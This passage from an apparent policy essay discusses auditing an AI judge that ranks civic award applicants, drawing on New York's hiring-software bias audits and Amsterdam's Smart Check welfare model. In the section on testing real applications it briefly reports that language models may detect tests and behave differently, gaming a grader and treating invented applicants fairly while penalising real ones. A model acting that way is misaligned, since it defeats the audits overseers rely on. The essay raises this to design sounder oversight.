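| Who authorised the criteria? | Whether the elected council voted on the instructions that the judge actually uses | Whether a council should rank its residents at all |
| Can applicants check the reasons? | How many of the stated facts are in the file, and whether the score falls when auditors delete them | Whether the reasons are good ones |
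| Do appeals work? | Appeal rates, reversal rates and waiting times for each group | What counts as a fair hearing |
| Can people stay out without loss? | Whether people who don't apply have lost jobs, homes or services | How much pressure makes a choice unfree |

Suppose the judge's explanation for a high score cites a food bank the applicant set up. If deleting the cited facts usually leaves the score the same, the judge's explanations are little help to someone who wants to challenge a result.

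A district's reversal rate depends on who appeals as well as on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 40 rejected applicants from Northside appeal and 10 win, while only 10 from Southside appeal and six win. The judge may have made more mistakes about Southside, or people there may appeal only when they are sure of winning. To tell which, the appeals panel could also review a random sample of unappealed rejections from each district. If it overturns the same share in both, the judge was probably equally accurate in each, and the city should find out why people in Southside so rarely appeal.

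### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use such software to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects members of one group by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

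An impact ratio can't show what caused a gap. In the shortlist example, Southside's ratio is 24/38, or 0.63, even though the judge's error rates are the same in both districts. A judge that took 2 points off every application with a Southside address would produce a ratio of about 0.7 between otherwise identical groups. Both ratios fall below 0.8, and only a test with paired records would show which judge penalises the address.

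For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, for up to half an hour each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses software in any of these ways. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

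The audits that employers did publish were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The rules also let employers leave out ratios for groups that are too small, and they left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous people.

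Employers have good reason not to publish a bad result. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one doesn't stop them from using the software, but publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can even exclude data from certain periods, as long as it discloses this.

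The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the state comptroller, reports that city officials checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The auditors also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department responsible.

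The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the department now has more money and staff and is paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions. But a separate state audit, reported by City & State (2026), found that New York relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A civic award scheme could therefore go unnoticed if the office running it did not report it.

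### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its own system much more thoroughly. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a statistical model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation for possible serious errors or fraud. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, gives four measures of how this version treated people:

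| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong. The figures imply that the city's reviewers thought about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others needed investigation. Because these rates differ, the two groups could be equal on all four measures only if the model made no mistakes.

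The city decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because an investigation can mean handing over bank statements or having officials visit your home. It retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to Western ones. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on that measure. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

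A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about everyone and could reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But reweighting the same data was unlikely to produce such a model.

In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city presented equal treatment as one advantage of the coming pilot. From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened real applications, nearly 1,600 over the whole pilot. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

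Some of the new bias may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and 10 percent of the men were wrongly flagged, a gap of 22 percent would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The city was still right to end the pilot in November 2023. The project manager admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and the city should have to show this before using the model to investigate people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

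Even with this much testing, the city never checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fair results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women. Combinations of traits quickly become too numerous to test. Five traits with two values each give 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 in each.

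An audit of legitimacy might have stopped Smart Check earlier. In March 2022, a 15-member council of welfare recipients, advocates and others told the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Elected city council members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and one felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. On paper, the city had consulted widely, and its data protection officer, a privacy commission and Deloitte had all approved.

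Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few others do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on the caseworkers, so stopping the model did not end the bias. The auditors of the civic award should likewise test the human panel that would replace the judge.

Outsiders can also audit private records without seeing them, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The journalists had to take the totals partly on trust because they could not check them against individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

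### Testing the judge on real applications

Smart Check passed its bias test but then failed in use. More than half of the past cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, and this difference may partly explain the failure.

Language models often recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, as GPT-5.5 did when told what its grader liked. Invented applicants with tidy, matching life stories are easy to spot, so a language-model judge could treat them fairly and still take points off real people for the same trait.

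The auditors should therefore sample live decisions. Each year they could copy 200 randomly chosen real applications, change the name or address in each copy, and mix the copies in with the ordinary applications. The copies can't be awarded grants, so no resident would lose a grant to a copy. If the live pairs show a bias that the invented pairs did not, the auditors should rely on the live pairs.

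Auditors should also record which version of the model the city used and the exact instructions the model received. If either changes, the earlier results no longer apply and the auditors have to repeat the tests.

### Findings that should stop the scheme

The city could fix some faults without stopping the award. If it can't tell the 15th applicant from the 60th, for example, it can draw lots. Other findings should stop it from using the judge until someone has corrected the problem and the auditors have tested it again:

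- The elected council never approved the criteria, or someone changed the instructions after it did.
- The judge takes off 2 points or more for a trait that has nothing to do with the work, or the auditors can't rule out a penalty that large.
- An afternoon of rewriting raises a score by more than a year of real volunteering does.
- Scores no longer have a clear connection with what people say when the auditors phone them.
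- Deleting the facts that the judge cites as its reasons usually makes no difference to the score.
- Residents who didn't apply have lost a job, a home or a public service because of it.
- The city won't let the auditors see live decisions or publish what they find.

The 2-point limit is a value judgment, so the council should vote on it before the first test. It should also decide what happens if an audit is missing. In New York, a missing audit usually has no consequences, so an employer with a bad result has reason not to publish it. The council could instead treat a missing audit as a failed one. A human panel would then identify the applicants with a reasonable claim and draw lots among them for the 20 grants, so that residents don't lose the money because the city failed to do the audit.
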